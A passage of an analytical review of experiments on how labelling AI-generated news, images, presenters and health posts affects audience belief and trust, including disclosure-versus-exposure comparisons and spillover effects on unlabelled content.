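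The comparisons are less clean for on-screen presenters. In *Artificial intelligence versus human news anchors*, Breviglieri, Guerreiro and Loureiro assigned 306 people to watch the same news video with either an AI-generated or a human presenter and found similar levels of trust. But only those who saw the AI presenter also read a description of personalised news technology. If the promise of personalised news appealed to them, it could have hidden a loss of trust caused by the AI presenter. With about 150 people per group, the study would also usually miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations.

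In *The detachment of responsibility*, Wang, Wu and Ni (2026) gave 211 people in China a message about pancreatic cancer screening from a doctor or a blogger, delivered either by the real person or by a digital avatar made to resemble that person. People who got the message from the avatar were less inclined to act on it than those who got it from the real person. They also thought the avatar was less able to take responsibility for what it said, and this difference was larger for the doctor than for the blogger.

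The explanation is plausible, since patients expect a doctor to answer for bad advice and nobody can hold an animation accountable. However, the researchers measured perceived responsibility but did not vary it, so something else about the avatar may have caused both results. The outcome was intention to act, so people may have believed the advice without planning to follow it. The result is still a warning for health agencies. Kim, Xu and Merrill found no such loss of intention when a synthetic voice gave a tornado warning, but a decision about cancer screening is more personal, and seeing a copy of a known person may bother people more than hearing an anonymous voice.

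How a station displays an AI disclosure affects whether viewers notice it. In an industry test of video advertisements reported in TV Technology's *Study*, a disclaimer during the first three seconds raised awareness of AI by 28%, and a label that stayed on screen throughout raised it by 36%. Viewers most often preferred an icon, which was the least effective at raising awareness. None of the labels significantly changed attitudes to the brand or liking for the advertisement. Labels may still affect attitudes to a news programme, because viewers expect news, unlike advertising, to be a record of events.

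### AI presenters on the air

Broadcasters have adopted AI presenters without waiting for better evidence. *AI anchors as transmitters of public diplomacy* (2025) lists Sana and Lisa in India, Hermes in Greece, Fedha in Kuwait and Ni Zhen in Taiwan. China's state news agency, Xinhua, introduced its first AI anchors in 2018, modelled on its own journalists, and does not always label them clearly. The same paper describes a planned experiment in which Americans will watch Xinhua's AI anchors with or without a label. In the Netherlands, the regional broadcaster Omroep Brabant uses artificial voices to read reports aloud, largely to make news more accessible, according to LUCDH's *The Rise of Artificial Voices and How We Perceive Them*.

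In 2025 the American company Entravision paired Geraldine "GeeGee" Guzman, a host on the Los Angeles station Jose 97.5, with Coyotec, an AI co-host that it openly promotes as the first Latino AI-powered radio personality. Radio Ink reports that Entravision credited the pairing with a 75% rise in weekly listeners among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 between March and April 2026. The pairing had begun the year before, so it is hard to see why the effect would appear in a single month. The figure also comes from the company itself, covers one group of listeners, and measures how many people tuned in, not whether they believed what they heard. It does show that pairing a human host with an openly artificial one need not drive listeners away.

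iHeartMedia, the largest American radio group, by contrast bans AI-generated presenters and advertises itself as "Guaranteed Human". It cites its own research, in which 90% of consumers wanted media made by real people. This appears to conflict with the blind test, where 47% said an AI voice would make no difference to them and 21% said they would like the station more. However, people can prefer human media in principle without objecting to a particular voice, and each company has a commercial reason to publish figures that favor it.

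### An AI picture beside a true story

A picture beside a story can be an illustration or a record of what happened. *Unspectacular Feed* notes that the Society of Professional Journalists asks reporters to label illustrations and reenactments clearly. Readers may mistake a photorealistic AI image for a record.

Adena and colleagues tested this with a real article from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics, about President Trump's use of the National Guard against protesters in Los Angeles. They used OpenAI's DALL·E to make an image that closely matched the composition and lighting of the article's original photograph, from the agency EPA. One group saw the AI image labelled "AI-generated image (created using OpenAI's DALL·E)", and another saw the photograph with the photographer's credit. The other two groups saw either the AI image or the photograph with no label or credit.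 Participants chose whether to receive the site's weekly newsletter, then answered yes or no to whether the image was AI-generated.

| Picture | Thought it was AI-generated | Wanted the newsletter |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no credit | 47.2% | 36.5% |
| Photograph, agency credit | 42.9% | 39.3% |
| AI image, no label | 45.8% | 37.0% |
| AI image, labelled | 51.6% | 37.2% |

Without a credit or label, people could not tell the photograph from the AI image and judged each to be AI about equally often. The 47.2% figure includes guesses, because the question offered no "unsure" option, so it does not show that nearly half the audience firmly suspected a fake. Few people took in the label, and only about half answered correctly even when a line under the picture named DALL·E.

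Demand for the newsletter hardly changed. The label on the AI image shifted it by 0.2 points, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out an average change of more than about 5.5 to 7.8 points, but a loss of three or four points, which would make the newsletter about a tenth smaller, could have gone undetected.

The one clear difference in the outlet's perceived quality (the average of ratings for accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality) was that people who saw the labelled AI image rated it lower than people who saw the credited photograph. Both the picture and the wording beneath it differed between these two groups, so the gap reflects both changes. For an editor deciding whether to label an AI image they have already chosen, the relevant comparison is between the labelled and unlabelled AI images, where the team reports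 no significant loss in perceived quality.

### Why belief about a picture is not a label effect

The most quoted result from this experiment is much larger. People who thought the image was AI-generated wanted the newsletter less and rated the outlet lower, by about 10 percentage points, even when the photograph was real. This does not show that noticing an AI picture causes a 10-point drop.

The researchers randomly assigned the picture and line of text people saw, but not what people believed. Participants who saw the uncredited photograph all had the same picture and no label, so neither can explain why those who called it AI were less interested in the newsletter. These people may have trusted the news less to begin with, which would make them both suspect the picture and decline the newsletter. Alternatively, because the team asked about the picture after participants had accepted or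 refused the newsletter, some who had refused may have been readier to find fault with the picture.

Adena and colleagues also report that the AI image raised demand by about 10 points among people who were wrong about the picture and lowered it by about 10 among people who were right. This pattern would appear even if the picture had no effect, so it doesn't show that AI pictures attract readers until they notice. Suppose that, whichever picture they saw, 42% of people who think it is real want the newsletter, compared with 32% of people who think it is AI. People who are right think the photograph is real and the AI image is AI, so their demand is 10 points lower for the AI image. People who are wrong think the reverse, so their demand is 10 points higher for it.

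| | Saw the photograph | Saw the AI image | Apparent effect of the AI image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about the picture | 42% | 32% | −10 points |
| Wrong about the picture | 32% | 42% | +10 points |

The two apparent effects are the same gap between believers and doubters, measured in opposite directions. The team's results fit this reading, because demand did not differ systematically between the four groups once the team separated people by what they believed.

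To get closer to cause and effect, the team used only the changes in belief produced by the randomly assigned label and credit, a method called instrumental variables. The label raised the share who called the AI image AI by 5.8 points, and the credit lowered the share who called the photograph AI by 4.3, a combined shift of about 10 points. As belief that the image was AI rose, the perceived quality of the outlet fell significantly. Demand for the newsletter also fell, but that estimate is very imprecise. Dividing the published shares gives a loss in demand of about 26 points among people whose belief changed, plus or minus roughly 70 points, so the method can neither confirm nor refute a loss of 10 points.

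The result for quality is better evidence that beliefs about a picture's origin matter, but it rests on the assumption that the credit and the label affect opinions of the outlet only by changing those beliefs. A photographer's credit might also make a site look professional, and a label might make it look honest or cheaply made.

An AI label on an image can also affect how people see the rest of an article or post. One participant wrote that, because of the line about DALL·E, they assumed the whole article was AI-generated. A magazine creator interviewed for *Unspectacular Feed* did not disclose small AI edits to images for fear that viewers would think the entire post was AI-generated. A newspaper that labels an AI drawing beside the bridge report could prevent this by adding that a reporter wrote the story.

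### Process labels and harm labels

In the experiments on misleading images, labels clearly lowered belief. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues ran the two experiments reported in *Labeling AI-generated media online* in October and December 2023, with 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already identified as misleading, drawn from 14 such posts in October and 29 in December. After an unrelated task meant to distract them from the label, participants said how much they believed the post's claim, for example that Donald Trump had confronted police officers during an arrest in New York or that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism.

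The overall drops of 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations are averages over several process and harm labels. In December the team systematically combined the two kinds of label. The next table shows how much each label changed belief compared with the same post without a label. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published averages.

| Label | Kind | Effect on belief (standard deviations) |
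|---|---|---|
| **October 2023** | | |
| "AI-Generated" | Process | −0.14 |
| "Artificial" (edited or digitally altered) | Process | about −0.20 |
| "Manipulated" | Mixed | −0.27 |
| "False" (reviewed by fact-checkers) | Harm | −0.23 |
| **December 2023** | | |
| Generated using AI | Process | about −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | Process | about −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | Harm | about −0.21 |
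| Altered, and could mislead | Both | −0.28 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | Both | −0.34 |

In October the plain AI label lowered belief less than "Manipulated" did, and perhaps less than "False", although the second difference could be due to chance. In December the plain AI label lowered belief about as much as an explicit warning that the image could mislead. Using both lowered belief more than the AI label alone, but by less than their separate effects combined, probably because viewers drew partly the same conclusion from each.

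The two kinds of label differed more clearly in their effect on what people said they would do. In October the "AI-Generated" label left willingness to share, like or comment on a post almost unchanged, while each of the other three reduced sharing and liking. In December the effects on behaviour were smaller, and many were no longer statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. People may share a picture because it is funny or striking, even when they doubt it. On this evidence, a platform that wants to slow the spread of a fabricated image should warn about the harm, not only say that the image is AI-generated.

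Participants also rated the AI label much better than "could mislead people" at explaining how the image came about. In December they rated it more helpful for judging whether the content was true as well. Many of them therefore treated a label about how the image was made as a judgment of its accuracy.

That mistake is useful when the picture is fake but harmful when an honest newsroom attaches the label. These experiments cannot measure that harm because every post in them was misleading.

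The effect on accurate stories may also differ from the 0.2 standard deviations found for misleading posts. In those posts the picture was usually the only evidence for the claim, so viewers who learn that software made the image of Trump and the police are right to stop believing that the confrontation happened. If a newspaper puts an AI picture beside its report on the Mill Street bridge, the council's vote and the reporter's account still support the story, and a careful reader should not doubt it. That would make the penalty smaller for accurate stories, but people believe true stories more to begin with, which leaves more room for belief to fall.

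The effect sizes weakly suggest that viewers were not using the label to detect fakes. If they were, it should have lowered belief in obvious fabrications much more than in an ordinary policy article. The plain AI label lowered belief in these fabrications by 0.14 and about 0.23 standard deviations, and a ChatGPT notice lowered the perceived accuracy of the British article on universal basic income by about 0.18. The two teams used different media, samples and questions, so the similarity may be a coincidence. The experiment that paired AI images with both true and false claims is better evidence, and its labels increased doubt about both.

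Wittenberg and colleagues acknowledge that researchers urgently need to find out how labels affect content that isn't misleading. They note that much AI-generated content is entertainment with little capacity to deceive, and that platforms often label every AI image they detect. They showed each participant a single post with a small banner under it, and some admitted they had not noticed the banner at first.

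## Trust in the organisation that discloses

Experiments have found that disclosing AI authorship can lower trust in an organisation with little effect on belief in its information, and vice versa. In Toff and Simon's experiment, an AI label lowered trust in an invented news organisation but barely changed ratings of its articles' accuracy. In a study of public health posts, a notice lowered belief in the posts but barely changed trust in the agency.

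Doubt about a single story probably harms a publisher less than loss of trust in the publisher itself. If a newspaper reports that a bridge is closed until June, doubt about that story stops mattering when the bridge reopens, but a reader who has stopped trusting the newspaper brings that distrust to every later story, including those produced without AI.

Researchers disagree about which readers lose trust. In the survey behind Trusting News' *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, people who already distrusted the news were more likely to report that an AI disclosure had lowered their trust. Toff and Simon found the loss mainly among people who trusted the news. The method may explain the difference, because the Trusting News respondents described their own reactions, and someone who dislikes journalists can report losing trust they never had.

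### Thirteen experiments on admitting AI use

*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people. In every experiment, people had less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. Ober (2025) gives three of the results in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it.

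These losses look much larger than those in the news experiments, although Ober gives the percentages without the rating scales. Trust in Toff and Simon's invented outlet fell by 4% of the scale's range, or 7% of its starting level. If the Arizona figures are also percentages of the starting level, the Arizona losses were more than twice as large.

The tasks may explain the gap. According to the journal's summary, *New article in OBHDP (May 22nd, 2025)*, the experiments covered communications, analysis and artistic work by supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, creatives and investment funds. None involved a newsroom. A student depends on one professor's judgement for a grade, and a client pays a designer for skill, so both have a personal stake in who did the work. A newspaper reader risks less and can check a fact such as a council vote elsewhere. The closest match to news is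 the investment advertisement, in which an organisation addresses strangers, but those strangers were deciding whether to trust it with money.

Trust fell even when the notice said that AI was used only for proofreading or that a person had reviewed the output. In Altay and Gilardi's experiment, by contrast, defining "AI-generated" as light polishing removed the penalty for headlines. Both findings can hold if readers judge a headline by whether it is likely to be true and a person by whether they did their own work. A professor who needed help may then seem less diligent, even though polishing a headline need not make it less true.

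Trust also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. A newspaper that labels stories because the law requires it therefore can't count on that requirement to protect readers' trust, though the summary doesn't say whether the fall was equally large in both cases. Trust fell even when people already knew that AI was involved, and it fell most when someone else revealed AI use that had been hidden. For that reason, the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) suggests that being open may be the better policy in the end.

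### Why an admission costs trust

Schilke and Reimann propose that disclosing AI use lowers trust by reducing legitimacy, the perception that someone's conduct is proper for the setting. People expect human effort in writing and thinking, and disclosure shows that the work did not meet that expectation. On this account, readers object to the use of AI, and disclosure lowers trust only because it reveals that use.

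A year later, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, divided legitimacy into three perceptions: whether the conduct is typical, whether the person is committed to the job, and whether the work authentically reflects their own judgement. They asked 130 Americans to imagine an acquaintance in human resources who says that she screens job applicants with ChatGPT. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether her disclosure was socially appropriate and explained them in writing. A language model then scored each answer from 1 to 10 on typicality, commitment and authenticity. When the question was whether her conduct was accepted practice, typicality scored 5.63, commitment 3.36 and authenticity 3.01.

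The wording of the questions made that pattern likely. The first question defined its subject as conduct "seen as common practice", so people unsurprisingly wrote about what is common. The question about morality likewise included the word "sincere". The answers show that people can voice these concerns when asked, but not that the concerns drive their reactions.

The second study was an experiment in which participants judged someone who either disclosed or did not disclose using AI. Disclosure lowered perceived typicality, commitment and authenticity, along with trust, and the pattern was the same in a replication. Schilke and Reimann theorise that people first notice that the conduct is unusual and only then question the person's commitment and authenticity. The data are consistent with that order but do not establish it, because the experiment varied only the disclosure.

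Readers of the bridge story might go through the same steps, first thinking that newspapers don't normally work this way, then wondering whether anyone attended the council meeting, and then becoming unsure whose judgement they are reading. If the reaction does begin with surprise, it should weaken as AI becomes ordinary. The researchers cite a worldwide survey of 13,000 people in which about half had used AI at work. But trust also fell among people who knew AI well and used it often. People can find AI normal in their own work and still expect reporters not to use it.

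### A health agency, before and after

In *The disclosure dilemma*, Jacob Long and colleagues compared the effects of a public body disclosing its use of AI with the effects of having that use exposed. In December 2024 they recruited 1,500 Americans and showed each one four real posts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, about melanoma, strep throat, antibiotics and hearing loss. As far as the researchers knew, people had made all the posts, so the quality of AI writing could not affect the results.

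There were five groups. The first saw the posts without labels, and the second saw them with a badge and caption denying any use of AI. The third saw notices that AI had edited the posts, and the fourth saw notices that AI had generated them. The fifth saw unlabelled posts and then read that, according to recent news reports, the CDC had been using generative AI for such messages and had decided not to disclose it. Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 7 and answered two factual questions about it. At the end, they rated the CDC on the same scale.

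| | Notice from the start | Exposure afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the posts | −0.18 points (3% of the range) | Not measured |
| Trustworthiness of the CDC | −0.01 (almost none) | −0.51 (8.5%) |
| Answers to factual questions | Odds of a correct answer 17% lower | Not measured |

The posts lost about as much credibility as news labelled as AI-written does, and those labelled "edited" were no more credible than those labelled "generated". The CDC's trustworthiness did not detectably change when the agency disclosed its AI use up front, and the margin of error rules out a loss of more than about 3% of the range. When its AI use was exposed instead, its trustworthiness fell by 8.5%, with an interval of roughly 5 to 12%.

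The paper reports that disclosure lowered the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points, but that figure combines the early notices with the later exposure, and nearly all of the loss came from the exposure.

Early disclosure may not have fully preserved the agency's credibility. Long and colleagues measured perceived expertise as well as trustworthiness, and disclosure lowered expertise ratings by 0.19 points. They report that result only for early and late disclosure combined, so the early notice may have made the CDC look somewhat less competent. People who saw a notice from the start rated the CDC only 0.11 points more transparent than people who saw none, a difference that chance could easily produce.

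The paper describes the 17% figure as a drop in information retained, but it is a drop in the odds of a correct answer. On average, participants answered 6.32 of the eight questions correctly, or 79%, which is odds of about 3.8 to 1. Reducing those odds by 17% gives about 3.1 to 1, or 76%. The notice therefore lowered scores by about three percentage points, or a quarter of one question out of eight. A health agency would still want to avoid that loss, but it is much smaller than a 17% loss of information. The loss probably did not come from the badge distracting people, since those who saw a similar badge denying AI use learned as much as those who saw no badge.

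Participants in the exposure group learned that the CDC had used AI, that it had chosen to hide this, and that journalists had found out. The experiment can't separate the effects of these facts, and it had no group in which the agency itself later admitted using AI. A newsroom that discovers an undisclosed AI draft and tells its readers first might lose less trust than the 8.5% measured here. The posts were also uncontroversial. Participants rated the CDC immediately after reading about the concealment, so the loss could shrink with time.

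### Learning about AI afterwards

In a Japanese experiment, *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025) had 261 people read texts by a fictitious author and rate that author. Participants then learned that AI had written or edited a stated share of the text, from 0 to 100%, saw those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again. GPT-4o had in fact written everything. The larger the stated share, the more the author's ratings for trustworthiness and competence fell, even though nobody had accused the author of hiding anything.

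Only one of the 18 texts was a news article, a report of a natural disaster, and it received about 55 of the 990 evaluations. The losses were largest for personal writing such as letters to friends, where readers expect sincerity. For descriptive texts, which included the news report, readers complained most often about the author's credibility and expertise. One objected that "it's unclear whether the author has actually verified that information". That complaint is more relevant to a newsroom than one about a lack of warmth, and an editor can answer it by saying who checked the facts.

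Nakano and colleagues asked people the same questions before and after telling them about the AI, which invites them to change their answers. The study also had no group that learned about the AI before reading. Its results show that people revise their opinion of an author, but not that late disclosure does more harm than early disclosure.

For journalism, the only direct comparison comes from *Perceptions of AI-generated news*, which found significant harm only when concealed AI use was revealed later. The harm extended to the article itself, so learning about concealed use can apparently make people doubt what they have already read, a possibility the CDC experiment left open. The published abstract gives no effect sizes, but it reports that the effect of disclosure on clicks to "read more" depended on whether the story was about politics, health or finance.

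### News outlets and undisclosed AI

News organisations often use AI without disclosing it, as *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* found for the American press. It is also no longer rare for their use of AI to be exposed. By July 2026, the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI mistakes and scandals in journalism (Tobitt, 2026, *AI in journalism*) included outlets ranging from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times.

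AI use in journalism has come to light in several ways. In September 2026 a reporter accused Cleveland.com of putting her byline on an AI-written article without her knowledge (Harrison Dupré, *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, 2026). A month later, Waugh (2026) reported in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that a single writer who appeared to rely heavily on AI was producing more than 50 stories a day for the business site Quartz. A suspicious pitch to The Local, a Toronto magazine, led its editor, Nicholas Hune-Brown, to a freelancer who had placed fake stories with major newsrooms (Nuñez, *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, 2026). The Washington Sun removed or updated articles that had improperly used AI and replaced at least one with an editor's note (Editor and Publisher, *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly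 used AI*).

Publishers sometimes disclose suspected AI authorship themselves. On 30 November 2026 a small literary journal received an anonymous email about one of its contributors, and three days later it apologised to readers in *We Got Hosed* (The Martello Journal, 2026). The editors wrote that they were very confident they had published AI-generated material. The contributor denied it, and the editors withheld the name because they could not be certain.

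An outlet can also face the accusation without proof. *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes readers who ran a New York Times opinion essay through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. Pangram attributed more than 70% of the essay to AI. The essayist denies using AI for it, and the newspaper forbids contributors to do so. Even a publisher that has never used AI may have to answer such charges, and nobody can prove from the text alone that a person wrote it.

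None of these reports measures how far readers' trust fell, so they can't confirm the 8.5% loss from the CDC experiment. Several also involve fake stories or a false byline, which would damage an outlet even without AI. The experiments, by contrast, used accurate content. And because undisclosed AI use makes the news only when someone notices it, these cases can't show how often it goes undetected.

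### Three outcomes for a publisher

A publisher that uses AI on an accurate story can disclose it or stay silent, and silence has two possible endings.

| Outcome | Belief in the story | Trust in the organisation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose at the start | Usually falls by 2 to 5% of the scale | No detectable loss of trustworthiness for the CDC; 4% loss for an invented outlet | Randomised experiments, though few on real news organisations |
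| Stay silent, and nobody finds out | No penalty | No penalty | Control groups in the same experiments; the secrecy itself is an assumption |
| Stay silent, and someone reveals it | Fell in one preliminary news experiment; not measured for health posts | 8.5% loss for the CDC | Staged exposures in experiments; no before-and-after measurements at a real outlet |

The middle row is true almost by definition, because a reader who never learns about the AI can't penalise its use. It also depends on the text being as good as a reporter's, which it often is. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers who did not know about the AI found altered posts as trustworthy as the originals. The CDC participants did not suspect AI either, but people had made those posts, so this is poor evidence that AI text goes unnoticed. Some readers become suspicious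 without a label, as Dibia found in book reviews.

Whether silence pays depends on the chance of exposure. On trust alone, the CDC figures favour disclosure even when that chance is low, since an early notice cost 0.01 points and exposure 0.51. But the notice also cost 0.18 points of belief in the posts. If an agency cares equally about both, disclosure costs it 0.19 points for certain and silence costs 0.51 multiplied by the chance of exposure. The two are equal when

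0.51 × p = 0.19, so p ≈ 0.37

Silence would therefore be the better strategy if the chance of exposure were below 37%. If exposure also lowered belief in the posts by 0.18 points, the threshold would drop to about 28%. An agency that values its reputation more than any single post would set the threshold lower still. These thresholds leave out honesty, and Long and colleagues call the silent strategy ethically questionable even where it would work.

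The chance of exposure grows with each undisclosed item. If a newspaper publishes 100 undisclosed AI drafts and each has an independent 1% chance of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. However, everyone in the exposure group of the CDC experiment read about the concealment, while many subscribers would never see a report in the trade press. If half of the newspaper's readers heard about a discovery, the average reader's chance of learning of the concealment would be about 32%, which is below the first threshold and above the second.

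## Effects on content that carries no label

An AI label on one item can also change how much people believe the unlabelled items around it. Suppose a local newspaper labels an AI-drafted sports round-up and prints an unlabelled report about a bridge next to it. One reader assumes the newspaper labels everything AI wrote, so she concludes that a reporter covered the bridge and believes the story a little more. Another believes it a little less because he thinks a newspaper that uses AI for sport may use it anywhere.

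Her reaction is an example of the implied authenticity effect, in which AI labels on some content make people more likely to believe that unlabelled content is real. His is an example of generalised distrust, in which a reminder that some content is synthetic makes people believe all content less, including true content. Whether either one helps accurate information depends on how much of the unlabelled content is true. The table shows what happens when labels elsewhere in a feed change a reader's belief in each of 100 unlabelled posts by two percentage points.

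| Unlabelled posts | Implied authenticity (+2 points) | Generalised distrust (−2 points) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 true, 10 false | Believes 1.8 more true posts and 0.2 more false ones | Believes 1.8 fewer true posts and 0.2 fewer false ones |
| 10 true, 90 false | Believes 0.2 more true posts and 1.8 more false ones | Believes 0.2 fewer true posts and 1.8 fewer false ones |

When some publishers label their AI stories, the implied authenticity effect benefits both newsrooms that work without AI and hoaxers who put false captions on old photographs.

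People are already more inclined to doubt true news than to believe false news, according to Pfänder and Altay's meta-analysis of 67 papers, and generalised distrust adds to this mistake. Höltervennhoff and colleagues, who cite the meta-analysis, found the same tendency in their own participants, whose average response bias was 0.47, where zero would mean no bias.

### The implied truth effect

In research on fact-checking, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) found that putting warnings on some false headlines led people to rate the headlines without warnings as more accurate. They called this the implied truth effect. A reader who sees that a platform puts warnings on false stories may assume that a story without one has passed a check.

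Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1. In the first experiment, a warning lowered belief in the flagged headline by 0.032 and raised belief in unflagged headlines, the implied truth effect, by 0.011. In the second, with larger and more noticeable warnings, both effects grew, and the implied truth effect was still about a third the size of the warning effect. When Pennycook and colleagues also labeled true headlines "Verified", the implied truth effect disappeared, probably because readers no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval.

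When fact-checkers have flagged some headlines as false, a reader is right to believe the unflagged ones slightly more. If 20 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers flag 10 of them, 80 of the remaining 90 are true, which raises the share of true headlines from 80% to 89%. She would be mistaken, though, to assume that the fact-checkers had caught every false headline.

A reader who believes a post because it has no AI label makes two inferences, first that a person made it and then that it is true because a person made it. The first inference fails whenever a platform misses an AI image. The second fails more often, because people can put false captions on genuine photographs without using AI. First Draft's *There are lots of ways to label AI content* asked whether labels on some media would create an "implied un-manipulated effect" for the rest.

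### Twelve Instagram posts in Germany

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested the idea on images in April 2025. They recruited 877 German Instagram users through Prolific and showed each 12 Instagram-style posts, mostly about politics. Six had authentic photographs that news outlets had published. The other six had AI-generated or altered images that fact-checkers at the German news agency DPA had identified, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring.

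One group saw no labels. In the other two, the survey labeled three of the six AI images, picked at random for each person. The label was "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other. For every post, participants said whether the event in the picture really happened, and the team converted the answers to a scale from 0 (definitely not) to 1 (definitely).

| Posts | Change compared with no labels |
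|---|---|
| AI images labelled "AI-generated" | −0.091 |
| AI images labelled "Misleading" | −0.093 |
| All unlabelled posts | +0.019 |
| Unlabelled authentic photographs | +0.024 |
| Unlabelled AI images | +0.011 (could be chance) |

The two labels lowered belief equally, perhaps because the small print under both mentioned AI. Belief in unlabelled posts rose by about a fifth as much as belief in labelled ones fell, and the confidence interval for the rise was 0.006 to 0.031. The team had predicted that the "Misleading" label would raise belief in unlabelled posts more than the other label did, but the published test compares only the labels' effects on the posts that carried them.

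The gain is statistically significant for authentic photographs and not for AI images, but this does not show that the labels helped only the authentic ones. The difference between the two gains was about 0.012 and could easily be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues describe their evidence on this point as weak. Which images gained matters a great deal for accurate information, because a gain corrects an error when the photograph is real but creates one when it is fake.

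On these figures, the labels improved discernment. Belief in the real events rose by 0.024. Belief fell by about 0.092 for half of the AI images and rose by 0.011 for the other half, an average fall of 0.04. The gap between belief in real and fake events therefore widened by about 0.065, from roughly 0.35. The design guaranteed much of this benefit. Every authentic photograph showed a real event and every AI image was misleading, so a reader who treated the label as a sign of falsehood was always right.

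Platforms miss many AI images. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a journalist posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and found the labelling inconsistent and often poor. The German figures give a rough idea of how much coverage a platform needs. If it labels a share *q* of the AI fakes, total belief in them falls as long as

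0.092 × *q* > 0.011 × (1 − *q*), so *q* > 11%

Using the gain of 0.019 for all unlabelled posts instead of 0.011 gives a threshold of 17%, so even patchy labelling should reduce belief in AI fakes overall.

Miscaptioned photographs reduce the net benefit of labels. Suppose the platform labels half of the AI fakes, so that belief in the average fake drops by 0.04, while belief in each misleading post with a genuine photograph rises by 0.024. If there are more than about 1.7 such posts for every AI fake, the labels increase total belief in false posts. This assumes that labels raise belief in false captions as much as in true ones, which the German experiment did not test. Höltervennhoff and colleagues included false claims with human-made photographs, and people believed them more often when labels were in use.

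That team suggests two reasons. People may have thought the platform labelled all false content, and so assumed that unlabelled posts were accurate. Or the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as cropping a picture or taking it out of context. Platforms could correct the misunderstanding by explaining what the label means, but if distraction is the cause, an explanation that mentions AI again might make it worse.

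The German spillover is small, and the sample was unusual. The average participant was 31, 60% had a degree or equivalent qualification, and only 20 people were aged 55 or over. The regression suggests that the gain shrank with age and would disappear in people's early forties, although a separate comparison of younger and older participants found no clear difference. The question also prompted participants to consider whether events were real, which people scrolling through Instagram may never do.

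Under the codebook, an unlabelled post counts as exposed only if the participant had already seen a label, so exposed posts came later in the session on average. If participants grew more trusting during the session, some of that increase would look like a spillover. The team could check for this by testing whether ratings drifted in the control group, which saw no labels.

### The null results

Several other experiments tested whether labels affect unlabelled content. In *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, labelling only some of the AI images made unlabelled content seem more authentic. The abstract reports no corresponding rise in belief in the unlabelled claims, and a person can think a photograph is real without believing its caption.

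Altay and Gilardi found no effect on unlabelled headlines in either of their experiments, whether a person or ChatGPT had written them. The next table gives each estimate as a percentage of its scale's range.

| Experiment | What the labels marked | Change for unlabelled items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and colleagues, first experiment | False headlines | +1.1% | 0.5 to 1.8% |
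| Altay and Gilardi, 2024 | AI headlines | +0.8% | −0.8 to 2.2% |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | AI images | +1.9% | 0.6 to 3.1% |

Altay and Gilardi's null result is compatible with the positive ones because its interval includes gains of 1.1% and 1.9%. Their experiment was too imprecise to distinguish a small spillover from none. Their estimate also combines accuracy ratings with willingness to share, and labels tend to affect willingness to share less.

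The design of their 2024 experiment may also have hidden the effect, because everyone, including the control group, had read beforehand that any AI-generated headline would be labelled. The control group then saw ten unlabelled headlines and had good reason to think that humans had written them all. If the implied authenticity effect works by persuading people that unlabelled items are written by humans, it would already have influenced the control group. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the 2023 experiment received no such notice and that experiment found no spillover either.

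Altay and Gilardi also looked for generalised distrust. Before and after seeing the headlines, participants in the 2023 experiment said how much they trusted most news, journalists and news on social media. Trust afterwards was about the same in every group. The 2024 experiment found no significant change either.

Wang and colleagues instead asked people how concerned they were about misinformation in online news. The ChatGPT notice lowered average concern by 0.014 points on a five-point scale. Judging from the published test, the notice is unlikely to have raised concern by more than about 2% of the scale's range. The short introduction to generative AI, which might have alarmed people, did not raise concern either.

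This is only partly reassuring, because concern about misinformation is loosely related to belief in a particular unlabelled story. Someone can worry a lot about falsehoods online and still trust the bridge report. Participants also read just one article, so the experiment did not test whether labelling one story changes belief in another that has no label.

### Why the same labels can push both ways

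The two spillovers may occur together. *It Works When It Works* reports a follow-up study in which earlier labels had almost no overall effect on whether people thought an unlabelled AI image was human-made. According to the abstract, the labels implied that unlabelled images were authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

A little arithmetic shows how that could come about. A label teaches a reader two things, that AI images are around and that the platform finds some of them. Let *b* be the share of all images that she thinks AI made, and *q* the share of those that she thinks the platform labels. The share of unlabelled images that she should suspect is

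*b*(1 − *q*) / (1 − *bq*)

Suppose a user thinks AI made 10% of the images in her feed, then raises her estimate to 40% after seeing AI labels on several posts. Her estimate for an unlabelled image should then depend on how thoroughly she believes the platform labels AI images.

| Share of AI images she thinks the platform labels | Share of unlabelled images she should suspect | Compared with 10% before |
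|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | Implied authenticity |
| 80% | 12% | Almost no change |
| 50% | 25% | Generalised distrust |

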